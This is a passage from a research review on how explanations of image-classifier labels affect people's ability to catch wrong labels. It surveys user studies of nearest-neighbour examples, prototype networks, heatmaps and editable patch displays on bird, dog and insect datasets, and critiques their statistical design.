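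The researchers repeated the comparison with dog breeds. According to the talk slides, accuracy on all labels rose from 63.55% to 69.21%. The gain was smaller than for birds but in the same direction, so the bird result is less likely to come from chance differences between the participants in each group. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many right labels people rejected, and an unequal mix of labels could also have shifted these averages.

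### Neighbours that look similar to people

A rival-class photograph can help only if it looks relevant to the person making the comparison. The PCNN study, like the earlier ones, used network features to determine which photographs were nearest. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained a network on people's judgements of similarity and tested whether the neighbours it selected were more useful.

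To collect the similarity judgements, the researchers showed people a reference photograph and two candidates and asked which candidate looked more similar to the reference. Each answer is a triplet of the reference r, the chosen candidate p and the other candidate q. For photographs of butterflies and moths, 80 online workers answered 50 questions each, giving 4,000 triplets.

The network, a small ResNet, then learned to name the class and to agree with people about similarity at the same time. Training minimised

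λ × classification loss + (1 − λ) × Σ max(d(r, p) − d(r, q) + 1, 0)

The sum runs over all triplets, d is the straight-line distance between feature vectors, and λ balances the two goals. Liu and colleagues used λ = 0.5. The second term penalises the network unless the candidate that people rejected is at least 1 unit further from the reference than the one they chose. If p is at a distance of 2.0 and q at 2.4, the penalty is 2.0 − 2.4 + 1 = 0.6. If q moves to 3.0, the penalty is zero.

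The test differed from an accept-or-reject task. Participants saw a photograph with one training example from each class and had to decide whether it was a butterfly or a moth. They did not see the AI's label. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the examples:

- Random examples from each class.
- The nearest example from each class, which Liu and colleagues call neutral decision support because it doesn't favour either answer.
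- The nearest example from the class that the AI predicted and the furthest example from the other class. They call this persuasive, because the contrast pushes people towards the AI's answer.

The researchers tested two versions of both the neutral and persuasive displays, one with examples chosen using the new network and one with examples chosen using an ordinary network trained only to predict the class. Each of the five conditions had 30 participants. They repeated the test with chest X-rays, asking lay people to decide whether a patient had pneumonia.

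| Examples | Accuracy, butterflies and moths | Accuracy, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Neutral, ordinary network | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Neutral, human-trained network | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Persuasive, ordinary network | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Persuasive, human-trained network | 97.8% | 90.0% |

On butterflies and moths, the ordinary network's nearest neighbours were 17 points worse than examples picked at random. On X-rays they were about as good as random ones. This is a concern for any display that shows several classes, because photographs that are near each other in a network's features may confuse people. The PCNN study had no group that saw random photographs from the rival species, so it can't show whether choosing the nearest ones helped.

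The human-trained network raised accuracy by 35 points, a surprisingly large gain given that people saw only a slight difference between the two networks' neighbours. In a separate test, 30 people compared pairs of examples from the photograph's own class and preferred the human-trained network's choice 53% of the time.

A likely explanation is that the networks differed mainly in the examples they chose from the other class, which the 53% figure doesn't cover. Training a network to separate butterflies from moths doesn't require it to preserve information about which moth looks most like a particular butterfly. In a simulation with invented insects, Liu and colleagues found that the ordinary network did about equally well with neutral and persuasive examples. They conclude that it failed to capture how people see similarity between insects of different classes, which is the similarity that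 rival-class displays depend on.

The butterfly test was small, however. Everyone judged the same 40 photographs from a dataset of 200, so a few confusing neighbours could have affected a whole group. The statistical tests compare people, so they don't show whether the result would hold for other photographs. Collecting enough triplets for 200 bird species would also be a much larger job than for the dataset's two butterfly and two moth species.

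The persuasive displays produced the highest accuracy mainly because the AI was almost always right. The ordinary network labelled 97.5% of the butterfly test photographs correctly, so people who always chose the class its examples favoured would score about the same. Participants shown the human-trained network's persuasive examples scored 97.8%. In the simulation, a person who looked only at irrelevant features, such as tail length, still gave the right answer every time with persuasive examples, because the classifier made no mistakes and the examples always favoured the right class.

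When the AI is wrong, the same method pairs the most similar example of the wrong class with the least similar example of the right one. Liu and colleagues expect this to cause over-reliance and advise against using it in practice. They included it to test how well a network's measure of similarity matches people's judgments. The AI made only about one mistake on the test set, which is too few to estimate how often the method would mislead people.

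The usual predicted-class display somewhat resembles the persuasive one because it shows only the nearest examples of the predicted class. Choosing those examples with a network trained on human similarity judgements could make the display riskier, because examples of a wrong class would look even more like the query. Liu and colleagues raise a related concern about using a separate network trained only on human similarity. Its examples would look convincing but have no connection to how the AI reached its label, so they trained one network both to label images and to choose examples.

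### Typical examples of the predicted class

Another way to make wrong labels less convincing is to keep to the predicted class but stop choosing examples purely for their closeness. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) tests a method that favours examples consistent with their class over ones that are merely near the query. Non-experts rated how correct the AI's labels were, with either these examples or ordinary nearest neighbours:

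| | Feature-guided examples | Ordinary nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of wrong labels | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Mean rating of right labels | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| True judgements | 70% | 65% |
| False judgements | 17% | 21% |
| Time per judgement | 12.9 seconds | 15.7 seconds |

With the feature-guided examples, people trusted wrong labels less and right labels about as much as before. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.003). If people had just become more doubtful in general, both ratings would have fallen, so this looks more like better judgement. With PCNN's rival-class examples, by contrast, people also accepted fewer of the right labels.

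The effect is modest, about a third of a rating point. Ratings also can't be converted into the yes-or-no answers of the bird studies without knowing the rating at which a person would accept a label. Still, the result fits the idea that wrong labels are convincing because the examples shown look so much like the image being classified, since the closest of 30 Caspian Terns should look more like an Elegant Tern than a typical Caspian Tern does.

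## Prototype patches as explanations of bird labels

In the displays described so far, the system searched for example photographs for each query image. A prototype network instead learns a set of small image patches during training, such as the head of a Caspian Tern, and labels each new photograph by how closely its regions match them. Kim and colleagues tested two such networks by asking people to judge bird labels from the patches, without seeing the species' names. With patches from ProtoPNet, the older network, people accepted 73% of the correct labels and 54% of the wrong ones.

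### How ProtoPNet scores a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, in *This Looks Like That*. Like the patch-matching classifiers, it computes a list of numbers for each cell of a 7-by-7 grid. It also stores 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of the 200 species in CUB-200. Each prototype is a list of the same length as a cell's list, so the network can measure the distance between any prototype and any cell.

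Training has three stages:

1. The network adjusts its features and prototypes together. Besides penalising wrong labels, training pulls at least one cell of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species and pushes cells away from the prototypes of other species.
2. The network replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from the training photographs of the same species. From then on, each prototype stands for a real patch that a display can show.
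3. The network adjusts the weights that link prototypes to species. A match with a species' own prototype starts with a weight of 1, and a match with another species' prototype starts with −0.5. This stage moves the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on ruling species out.

To label a photograph, the network finds the cell z closest to each prototype p and converts the distance into a similarity score:

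similarity = log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε))

Here ‖z − p‖² is the squared straight-line distance, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when z and p match exactly. Closer matches score higher. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a Clay-colored Sparrow scored 3.954 against a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against one of a Brewer's Sparrow. Those scores correspond to squared distances of roughly 0.02 and 0.31.

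The network then multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results for each species. Suppose there were only two species with two prototypes each, a weight of 1 for a species' own prototypes and 0 for the others, and ε = 0.0001. With invented distances, an Elegant Tern might score as follows:

| Prototype | Squared distance to the closest cell | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Caspian Tern, head | 0.05 | 3.04 |
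| Caspian Tern, wing | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Elegant Tern, head | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| Elegant Tern, wing | 0.40 | 1.25 |

The Caspian Tern scores 5.44 and the Elegant Tern 5.18, so the bird gets the wrong label. The head, which includes the distinctive bill, matches the Elegant Tern better, but someone who sees only the Caspian Tern's patches can't know that. Predicted-class examples have the same problem.

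On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes. With a ResNet-34, for instance, it labelled 79.2% correctly, against 82.3%. Chen and colleagues argue that in return for this small loss, the explanation shows how the network actually reached its label, which a post hoc heatmap may not do. That is true of the final sum, which anyone can check. But the similarity scores come from the network's own features, so two patches with a high score need not look alike to a person.

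### ProtoTree

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) arranges the prototypes in a decision tree, with one prototype at each branching point. If the closest patch in the photograph is at distance d from the prototype, the photograph goes right with weight exp(−d) and left with the remainder, so a distance of 0.1 sends 90% of the weight to the right and a distance of 2 sends 14%. Multiplying the weights along a path gives that path's influence on the label. The tree can also take a single branch at each point without losing accuracy. Unlike ProtoPNet's display, a path can show that a feature is missing. For example, a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye lead to the label Scarlet Tanager. After pruning, the tree has about 200 prototypes and uses about eight of them for a typical bird.

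### What people saw in HIVE

Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 people each, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They tested the prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, GradCAM heatmaps, and BagNet, a network that scores small regions of an image separately and displays the scores as a heatmap. They tested the prototype networks only on CUB-200, and the heatmaps on both CUB-200 and ImageNet.

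*HIVE* simplified the displays because pilot participants found the originals overwhelming. ProtoPNet's full explanation includes heatmaps, similarity scores and weights. According to the supplementary material, *HIVE* removed all three and shuffled the matched pairs so that people would judge the similarity for themselves. The ProtoTree display showed most of the path through the tree as already decided.

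In the agreement task, each person judged ten photographs, five of them with wrong labels. With the prototype networks, people first rated each matched pair from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar). They then rated the label on another four-point scale, from confident that it was wrong to confident that it was right. In the distinction task, people saw explanations for four species at once and tried to choose the correct species.

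### How often people believed wrong labels

The table shows results from the agreement task on birds. The last two rows come from extra studies in which people also saw three whole photographs of the predicted species. The d′ values, which measure sensitivity, are calculated from the published rates.

| Display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
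| ProtoPNet patches | 73.2% | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0.53 |
| ProtoTree patches | 66.0% | 62.8% | 37.2% | 0.09 |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.4% | 67.2% | 32.8% | 0.15 |
| BagNet heatmap | 75.6% | 57.6% | 42.4% | 0.50 |
| GradCAM with three photographs | 83.2% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 0.62 |
| BagNet with three photographs | 83.6% | 55.6% | 44.4% | 0.84 |

People accepted more than half of the wrong labels with every display. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, a tendency to believe a label when it comes with an explanation. They didn't include a group that judged labels without explanations, because the species' names were hidden and that group would have had no basis for judging. The study therefore can't show that the explanations caused the belief, and some of the acceptance may reflect a general tendency to say yes.

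Among the displays without extra photographs, ProtoPNet's patches gave the highest correct rejection rate. It was 14 points above GradCAM's, with a rough 95% interval of 2 to 26 points, but still no better than a coin toss. ProtoTree's patches barely helped people. People answered 86.5% of questions about a simple practice tree correctly, so a failure to understand the tree may not explain this result. In another version, the researchers asked people to mark the first step of the path they disagreed with, and accuracy was 52.8%, still close to guessing.

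With the three photographs, people accepted right labels 8 to 11 points more often and rejected wrong ones 2 to 4 points more often. People with BagNet's heatmap and the photographs told right labels from wrong ones at least as well as people with ProtoPNet's matched patches. The comparison is loose because the networks made different mistakes, and BagNet's may have been more obvious because it is less accurate (74.2% against ProtoPNet's 79.9%). Still, these results give little sign that prototype patches help people more than a few ordinary photographs of the species, which everyone in the dog and bird experiments by Nguyen and colleagues already had.

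Participants overestimated how well they had understood the explanations. Across all the studies, they rated their understanding at 3.8 after the task, just below "good", and at 3.5 after seeing their scores. They would switch to a network without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points for a high-risk use such as self-driving cars. How much people like an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it helps them catch mistakes.

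### Choosing among four explanations

The distinction task gives the following rates of correct choices on birds. Guessing would give 25%.

| Display | When the AI's label was right | When the AI's label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet patches | 54.5% | Not tested |
| ProtoTree patches | 33.8% | Not tested |
| GradCAM heatmap | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet heatmap | 45.6% | 32.0% |

For the prototype networks, the researchers used only photographs that the networks had labelled correctly. People took so long to work through ProtoPNet's explanations that each person judged just four photographs. The results show that people can often use the patches to pick out the right species when the network has also picked it, but the researchers did not test what happens when the network is wrong.

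The GradCAM results suggest that the skill may not carry over, because people could often see which species the network favoured without being able to tell that it was mistaken. When the network was wrong, the researchers showed people heatmaps for its three likeliest species and the true one. People identified the network's choice 53.6% of the time, but they chose the true species about as often as by guessing.

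In the distinction task, the true species is always on the screen, so people only have to find the best of four matches. In an accept-or-reject task, they have to decide whether a single match is good enough. A tendency to say yes doesn't help them in the distinction task, because everyone must choose exactly one species. Kim and colleagues chose this design to reduce confirmation bias, and hid the species names so that people could not rely on what they already knew. HIVE's agreement task is its nearest equivalent to the accept-or-reject task of Nguyen and colleagues, who did show the names, so its results are the ones to compare with theirs.

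### Matched patches that don't look alike

People who compare patches will be misled if the network's similarity scores don't match their own judgments of similarity. For ProtoTree, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.06 between these scores and people's ratings, which is practically none.

For ProtoPNet, the evidence of a gap between people and the network is weaker than it appears. The network's scores are not comparable across photographs, so the researchers correlated ranks instead. The correlations were −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task. The researchers interpret the lack of a significant negative correlation as a gap, which implies that a negative value means agreement, presumably because rank 1 is the network's best match. The reported p-values of 0.49 and 0.12 are consistent with only ten data points. With so few, even a correlation of −0.52 isn't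 significant, so the test could easily have missed moderate agreement.

People used their own sense of similarity to judge the labels. In ProtoPNet's agreement task, they rated the similarity of the matched patches at 2.9 on average for labels they accepted and 2.0 for labels they rejected. Many wrong labels therefore seem to have come with patches that people considered reasonably similar.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticised HIVE's design in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. They object that people may not agree on what "somewhat similar" means, that HIVE hid the similarity scores the network relies on, and that ProtoPNet's rectangles can cover parts of the bird when the network responded to the background. Their study tested six prototype networks on birds, cars and a small set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They outlined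 the most active area instead of drawing a rectangle around it, and asked people which of two matched pairs looked more alike. People could also answer "both" or "none".

People considered only 40% of ProtoPNet's pairs similar, and 35% of ProtoTree's. TesNet did best, at 43%. These rates may be somewhat low, since people could pass over a fairly good pair when a better one appeared beside it. But the researchers used the most important prototype for each photograph, so matches that hardly affected the label can't explain the result. The result supports Kim and colleagues' conclusion, using a different display and a simpler question.

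Davoodi and colleagues also asked people to predict which class the network had chosen. With ProtoPNet's patches, 96% of the answers were correct. But each prototype came with a class number and a confidence level, so people could have answered by picking the class number that appeared most often near the top, without comparing any birds.

Researchers can use artificial images to check the matches without asking people to judge them. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of computer-generated birds whose parts have known positions. Of 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet matched to prototypes, only 510 touched the same body part as the prototype, and about a quarter touched no part of the bird.

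*Birds look like cars* (2025) describes a manipulated network that used patches of cars as its prototypes and still identified 85% of birds correctly. It matched blue parts of birds with blue parts of cars, for example. Ordinary training doesn't produce such prototypes, but the case shows that high accuracy is not evidence that the matches make sense to people.

### Newer networks and wrong labels

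Two later studies of prototype patches on CUB-200 measured how often people caught wrong labels. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025) tested *EPIC*, which adds prototypes to a finished network without changing its labels. EPIC multiplies the features v by an invertible matrix U and the output weights A by its inverse. The two cancel:

(A U⁻¹)(U v) = A v

Training adjusts U so that each feature responds strongly to one kind of patch. The display shows the features that contributed most to the label, each with the training photographs that activate it most.

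Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024), two of whom also worked on EPIC, had earlier tested *InfoDisent*, which retrains only the last part of a network. The InfoDisent and EPIC studies each recruited 60 people per dataset through Clickworker, another online marketplace, and asked each person 20 questions modelled on HIVE's agreement task.

| Bird study | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
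|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 61.1% | 70.6% | 29.4% |
| InfoDisent | 80.7% | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| ProtoPNet, from HIVE | 73.2% | 53.6% | 46.4% |

With EPIC, people accepted wrong labels more often than right ones. This is unlikely to be due to chance, since there were 1,200 answers in all, though the paper doesn't report how many concerned wrong labels. One possible cause is that EPIC draws its photographs from the whole training set. If the predicted species is Caspian Tern, the photographs may show other species with a similar feature, so people can't use them to check whether the query bird looks like a Caspian Tern.

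Struski and colleagues write that people who used InfoDisent were significantly less overconfident than random guessing. The bird figures don't support this for wrong labels, since guessing would have rejected half of them and people rejected 43%. Both papers compare their results with ProtoPNet's figures from HIVE without repeating that study. The participants and networks differed, so it isn't clear whether either method is worse than ProtoPNet, but neither shows an improvement in catching mistakes.

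The newest user studies test whether people can interpret the patches. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people chose which of four image regions matched a prototype, or answered "none of the above". On birds, they did about as well with DisParQ as with PIP-Net, an older prototype network. In *ProDG* (2026), people chose which of two explanations better fitted a photograph, one from the classes the network scored highest and one from random classes. They were less accurate on birds than on ImageNet, as the researchers had expected because the species look so similar. Neither task required people to judge whether a label was wrong.

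### Attempts to make the matches clearer

Some researchers have responded by measuring whether a prototype always matches the same body part. Huang and colleagues (2022) proposed two scores for this in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, using the part locations supplied with a dataset. A prototype is consistent if it matches the same body part in different photographs, and stable if it still matches that part after a small change to the image. These scores would detect a network that matched a head with a foot, but not one that matched the heads of two tern species.

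Better scores on automatic measures may not help people. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how precisely GradCAM's heatmaps covered the object and how confident people were in the label. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) recommends user studies alongside automatic measures and notes that researchers often judge prototypes on anecdotal evidence.

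Other researchers have tried to make the explanations for different species easier to tell apart. ProtoConcepts, for example, illustrates each prototype with several patches instead of one. To test such networks, researchers show people explanations for the network's two leading species and ask which one it chose. Struski and colleagues collected results on birds from several papers, in which people identified the network's choice 51.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 60.0% with PIP-Net, 62.1% with ProtoConcepts and 67.9% with LucidPPN. Their own InfoDisent reached 64.7%, and guessing would give 50%. Yet people who used InfoDisent accepted most of its wrong labels, so an explanation can help people identify the network's choice without helping them notice that the choice is wrong.

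A single patch also doesn't show which features make it match. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype networks, points out that a high score might reflect colour, shape or something else. It suggests learning separate prototypes for colour, shape and texture, and developing similarity measures that agree with people's judgements. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users flag a prototype that mixes two ideas and sort its patches into two groups, and the system then splits the prototype along those lines.

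A new similarity measure that agrees more closely with human judgement could also increase over-reliance, as with neighbours chosen by a human-trained network. To help people catch mistakes, it would have to make patches for the right species look clearly more alike than patches for a wrong one.

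## Highlighting the matched region and letting users edit it

In the 2022 bird experiment, boxes around matched patches made people reject more labels, both right and wrong. Two later studies tested other additions to a display of similar images. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) marked a region in the query image and the matching region in a training image. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) let people change which patches the classifier compared. Neither study found clear evidence that the addition helped people tell right labels from wrong ones.

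### How the box finds its region

Kenny and colleagues explain labels that a network has already chosen, so their boxes have no effect on the label. Like the patch-matching classifiers, their method works with the grid of cells that the network computes for each image:

1. Score each cell of the query image by how much it adds to the predicted class's score, using a method called class activation mapping (CAM). Draw a box around the highest-scoring cell.
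2. Collect the 50 training images nearest to the query image.
3. Search the cells of those 50 images for the one most similar to the boxed cell, and draw a box around it.

The search in step 3 skips cells that matter little to the network. If ω is the feature vector of the boxed query cell, C(n, i, j) the vector of the cell at position (i, j) in training image n, and M(n, i, j) that cell's importance, the method chooses the cell that

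minimises ‖ω − C(n, i, j)‖

subject to M(n, i, j) > (highest importance in image n) / α

In the user study, α was 5, so if the most important cell in a training image scores 10, only cells that score above 2 can be the match. This limit is loose, since Kenny and colleagues found that the regions that pass it cover roughly two thirds of an average ImageNet photograph.

They chose CAM after testing it against other ways of measuring importance. In one test they hid the region of each query image that a method marked as important, or hid everything else, and recorded how the predicted class's score changed. In another they hid the important regions of the training images, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy it lost. CAM did best overall. These tests show that the regions affect the network's predictions, but not that seeing them helps a person judge whether the network's label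 is right.

CAM's box marks the region that most supports the predicted class, even when that class is wrong. EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr select patches by their similarity to the other photograph, without using the predicted class at that step.

Highlighting the matched regions could help or mislead people. In one example from the paper, the network labels a leopard a cheetah, and the boxes link spots and body parts that the two animals share. Someone who can't tell the animals apart would probably find that match convincing. In another example, from a second version of the method that uses irregular image segments, the network labels a zebra a fence because of the blue background and grass. The boxes make that mistake obvious because neither region contains a fence.

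### Ratings from 163 people

Kenny and colleagues recruited 163 native English speakers through Prolific. Each person saw 32 ImageNet photographs with the network's labels, of which 24 were wrong and 8 were right. The researchers picked the 24 errors at random from the network's real mistakes, but only from classes that people would easily understand, such as snail and lemon. A training image appeared beside each photograph as the explanation.

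People rated their agreement with the statement "The program's labelling of the image is correct" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), rather than accepting or rejecting the label. The study therefore measured how correct a label felt, and a change in the average rating doesn't show how many people would have switched from accepting a label to rejecting it.

The researchers divided the 24 mistakes into two sets of 12. Everyone saw one set with boxes and the other without:

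| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| 82 people | No boxes | Boxes |
| 81 people | Boxes | No boxes |

This is a good design because comparing the two cells in a column shows the effect of the boxes on the same photographs. But the paper's first result compares set B with boxes (average rating 1.93) to set A with boxes (1.77). The researchers conclude from this statistically significant difference (p = 0.03) that highlighting affects how people see some mistakes. Both averages come from photographs with boxes, however, so the difference can only be due to the photographs or the people. The researchers note that set B received higher ratings in general.

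The researchers found an effect of the boxes in a second analysis, which they devised after seeing the data. They classed wrong labels as ambiguous if people's average rating for them was above 2, which gave three in set A and four in set B. For the four in set B, the average rating was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without, so the boxes made these wrong labels seem slightly more correct.

The evidence for this is weak. The reported p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from just below 0 to 0.44 of a rating point. The result is also based on four photographs, so one or two of them could have produced most of it. The paper's text gives no corresponding result for the three ambiguous photographs in set A.

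The researchers report no effect of the boxes for the clearly wrong labels. People were already sure that these labels were wrong. The averages for set B imply that its eight unambiguous mistakes received ratings below 1.5, where 1 is the minimum. Ratings that low could hardly fall further, so the study was much better able to detect boxes making mistakes more convincing than boxes exposing them.

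The eight correct labels served as attention checks. The paper doesn't compare ratings of them with and without boxes, so readers can't tell whether the boxes changed people's judgement or just made them more willing to agree.

### A pie labelled "lemon"

Kenny and colleagues interpret the higher ratings as a benefit. One of the ambiguous photographs shows a pot pie decorated with lemons, and the network labelled it "lemon". The box marks the flesh of the lemon and links it to the same part of a lemon in a training image. People who see that the network was responding to the lemon can reasonably find the label less wrong. The researchers say that highlighting "appropriately" calibrates people's sense of correctness for such images, though they acknowledge that making wrong labels look less wrong may raise ethical concerns.

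The argument works for the pie because the photograph does contain lemons. To extend it to the other ambiguous photographs, the researchers would need to show that the labels for those were defensible too. They identified these photographs from people's ratings, and people can rate a label highly because it is partly right or because it is a convincing mistake. The revised ImageNet labels from the 2022 experiment could have helped separate the two cases.

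Earlier work gives some reason to worry that examples can make mistakes more convincing. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports an experiment in which people rated a network's mistakes on handwritten digits as more correct when they saw similar training images. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) reports that the examples did not change how people saw correct labels. The ratings of mistakes rose even though everyone in the experiment could read the digits and so had the knowledge to spot the mistakes.

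### What users of CHM-Corr++ could change

In the 2022 display, the classifier chose which patches to compare, and some of its boxes missed the feature that mattered. A person who noticed this could only distrust the label. CHM-Corr++, the interface that Nguyen and colleagues built in 2024, lets the person correct the choice of patches instead:

1. CHM-Corr labels the bird and shows which patches of the query image it used.
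2. The user edits this selection on the 7-by-7 grid, for example by adding the bird's head or removing a piece of sky.
3. CHM-Corr ranks the candidate training photographs again with the chosen patches, and shows the resulting label and matches.
4. After as many edits as they like, the user accepts or rejects the original label.

The comparison group saw CHM-Corr's ordinary explanation, with the patches that the classifier had picked, and could not change anything.

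An edit changes only which parts of the bird the classifier compares. The network's features and the pool of candidate photographs stay the same, so editing can't correct some mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues show a Chipping Sparrow that the classifier first labelled a Baird's Sparrow. Successive edits changed the label to Clay-colored Sparrow, Vesper Sparrow and Savannah Sparrow, all of them wrong.

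When an edit does change the label, the user has to decide what the change means. In one case, the classifier wrongly labelled a bird an Indigo Bunting, and an edit changed the label to Lazuli Bunting, a species that looked more like the bird. This encouraged people to reject the original label. In another, an edit changed the correct label, Rufous Hummingbird, to Anna's Hummingbird, which made people more likely to reject the original label.

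A label that changes after an edit is useful evidence of an error only if wrong labels change more often than right ones. More freedom to edit can weaken this evidence. Suppose, hypothetically, that a typical edit changes 60% of wrong labels and 30% of right ones. Someone who rejects every label that changes would then judge 65% of a balanced test set correctly. If they keep editing until 90% of wrong labels and 80% of right ones have changed, the same rule gives 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

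### Eighteen machine-learning researchers

The participants were 18 machine-learning researchers, who made about 1,400 decisions on CUB-200 photographs, or about 78 each. They were experts on systems like CHM-Corr, not on birds. They would have understood what it means to change the patches that a classifier compares, but that wouldn't help them identify which patch distinguishes two hummingbird species.

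About half of the labels were wrong. People who could edit the patches were right 73.57% of the time, compared with 72.68% for people who saw the static explanation, a difference far from significant (p = 0.749). Lay people with the same static display scored 69.72% in a 2022 study, so knowledge of machine learning may help little, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

These averages combine decisions on right and wrong labels, so they could hide opposite changes in the two rates, as happened with whole-image neighbours in 2022. The hummingbird and bunting cases suggest that editing could give people more reasons to reject both right and wrong labels.

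### How large a gain could the study have found?

A study this small can miss a useful improvement. The usual standard is an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the improvement is real. With 18 people in two equal groups, the smallest difference that meets this standard is

smallest detectable difference ≈ 1.4 × s

where s is the standard deviation of individual people's accuracy. Even if everyone were equally skilled, luck alone would make their scores vary. For a person who is right 73% of the time over 78 decisions,

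s = √(0.73 × 0.27 / 78) ≈ 5 percentage points

Real differences in skill would make s larger:

| Standard deviation of people's accuracy | Smallest difference that 18 people could reliably reveal |
|---|---|
| 5 points (luck alone) | 7 points |
| 8 points | 11 points |
| 11 points | 15 points |

The published test leads to a similar estimate. Dividing the 0.89-point difference by the reported t-statistic of 0.321 (ignoring its sign) gives a standard error of about 2.8 points. A test with that standard error can reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more.

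This is probably too optimistic. With 18 scores, a t-statistic of 0.321 would give a p-value of 0.752. The reported value, 0.749, fits a test on about 40 or more scores, so the researchers probably counted several rounds of answers from the same person as separate scores. Answers from one person tend to resemble each other, so treating them as independent makes an average look more precise than it is.

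Showing CHM-Corr's boxes to lay people in 2022 raised their accuracy by 4 points. If editing the patches helped as much, the 2024 study would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting the effect, even with the optimistic standard error. The rough 95% interval for the effect of editing runs from 5 points worse to 6 points better. This is good evidence against a very large gain, but editing could still help a little, make no difference or do harm.

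Nguyen and colleagues are careful in their title, saying that letting people guide the classifier "does not always improve" accuracy. In the abstract, they go further and present the result as a challenge to the belief that interactive explanations are inherently better. The result does challenge that belief as a general rule, since they found no sign of a benefit among people well placed to use the tool. But ruling out a gain of 2 or 3 points would require a study with several hundred participants.

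### People's impressions of interactive explanations

People can value control over an explanation without becoming better at judging labels. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, showed 24 people mock-up explanations of bird labels, including heatmaps and prototype patches. The participants varied in their knowledge of birds and of machine learning. Each of them tried static explanations and three interactive kinds:

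- A slider hid or revealed parts of the explanation according to their importance.
- Pointing at part of the explanation brought up the name of the body part, or its location on the bird.
- Six menus changed features of the bird itself, such as a red wing to a blue one, and the explanation and label changed to match.

People preferred the pointing tool to the static version and to the menus. Twelve of the 24 people found the menus overwhelming, partly because the six menus allowed 64 versions of each bird and it was hard to tell what effect each change had. In 61 of 72 trials with the menus, people made one change at a time and undid it before trying the next. Still, 20 people found the menus useful for understanding how the AI reasoned.

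Panigrahi and colleagues asked people which parts of the bird mattered most and least according to the explanation, but did not test whether they could spot wrong labels. They warn that people might keep changing an image until the explanation fits what they already believed. CHM-Corr++ carries the same risk, since a user who doubts a label can keep changing the patches until the label changes. Panigrahi and colleagues advise allowing only one change at a time, which would make each result easier to interpret but would not stop someone from trying many changes one after another.

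### More detail about the match

The boxes and editable patches show people more about why the classifier chose its label. But a box linking two lemons, or two patches of spotted fur, doesn't show whether a rival class would match as well. CHM-Corr++ sometimes shows this, because an edit that changes the label also brings up photographs of a rival species. Users see the rival only if they happen to pick patches that change the label, whereas the PCNN display shows everyone four rivals.

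Changing which examples users see has worked better for ratings than marking the matched region. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* tested 98 people on handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script unfamiliar to them, and found that more typical examples lowered the ratings of wrong labels by about a third of a point. The boxes that Kenny and colleagues used raised the ratings of four ambiguous mistakes by 0.21. The two studies used different images, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable. But a typical example can make a mismatch easier to see, while a box on the best-matching region draws attention to where the mismatch is smallest.

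## Bird knowledge and faulty explanations

Few people in the experiments so far had much knowledge of the birds or dogs they judged. In the dog experiment, people who said they knew a breed did no better on it, and the machine-learning researchers who edited patches in 2024 were experts on classifiers, not birds. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, recruited people who could name many of the birds themselves. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.)

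In another test, the AI named the right species but showed photographs of other species, which can't happen when every example comes from the predicted class. People were less likely to reach the right answer in this test, whether or not they knew birds.

### Who took part

The researchers recruited 136 people through birding and conservation groups and through Prolific, where they looked for people who worked with nature, science or animals. Of these, 67 saw example images and 69 saw short text descriptions.

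Everyone first took a quiz on six birds. Three were easy, such as the Downy Woodpecker, and three were hard, such as a female Hooded Warbler, which looks very different from the male. A clustering program then used the scores to divide people into two groups, which the researchers call experts and non-experts:

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 84% | 39% |
| Saw example images | 42 | 25 |
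| Saw text | 41 | 28 |

The term "expert" overstates these participants' knowledge of birds. In the main task, the experts in the image group named 46% of the birds correctly without help, and the non-experts named 8%.

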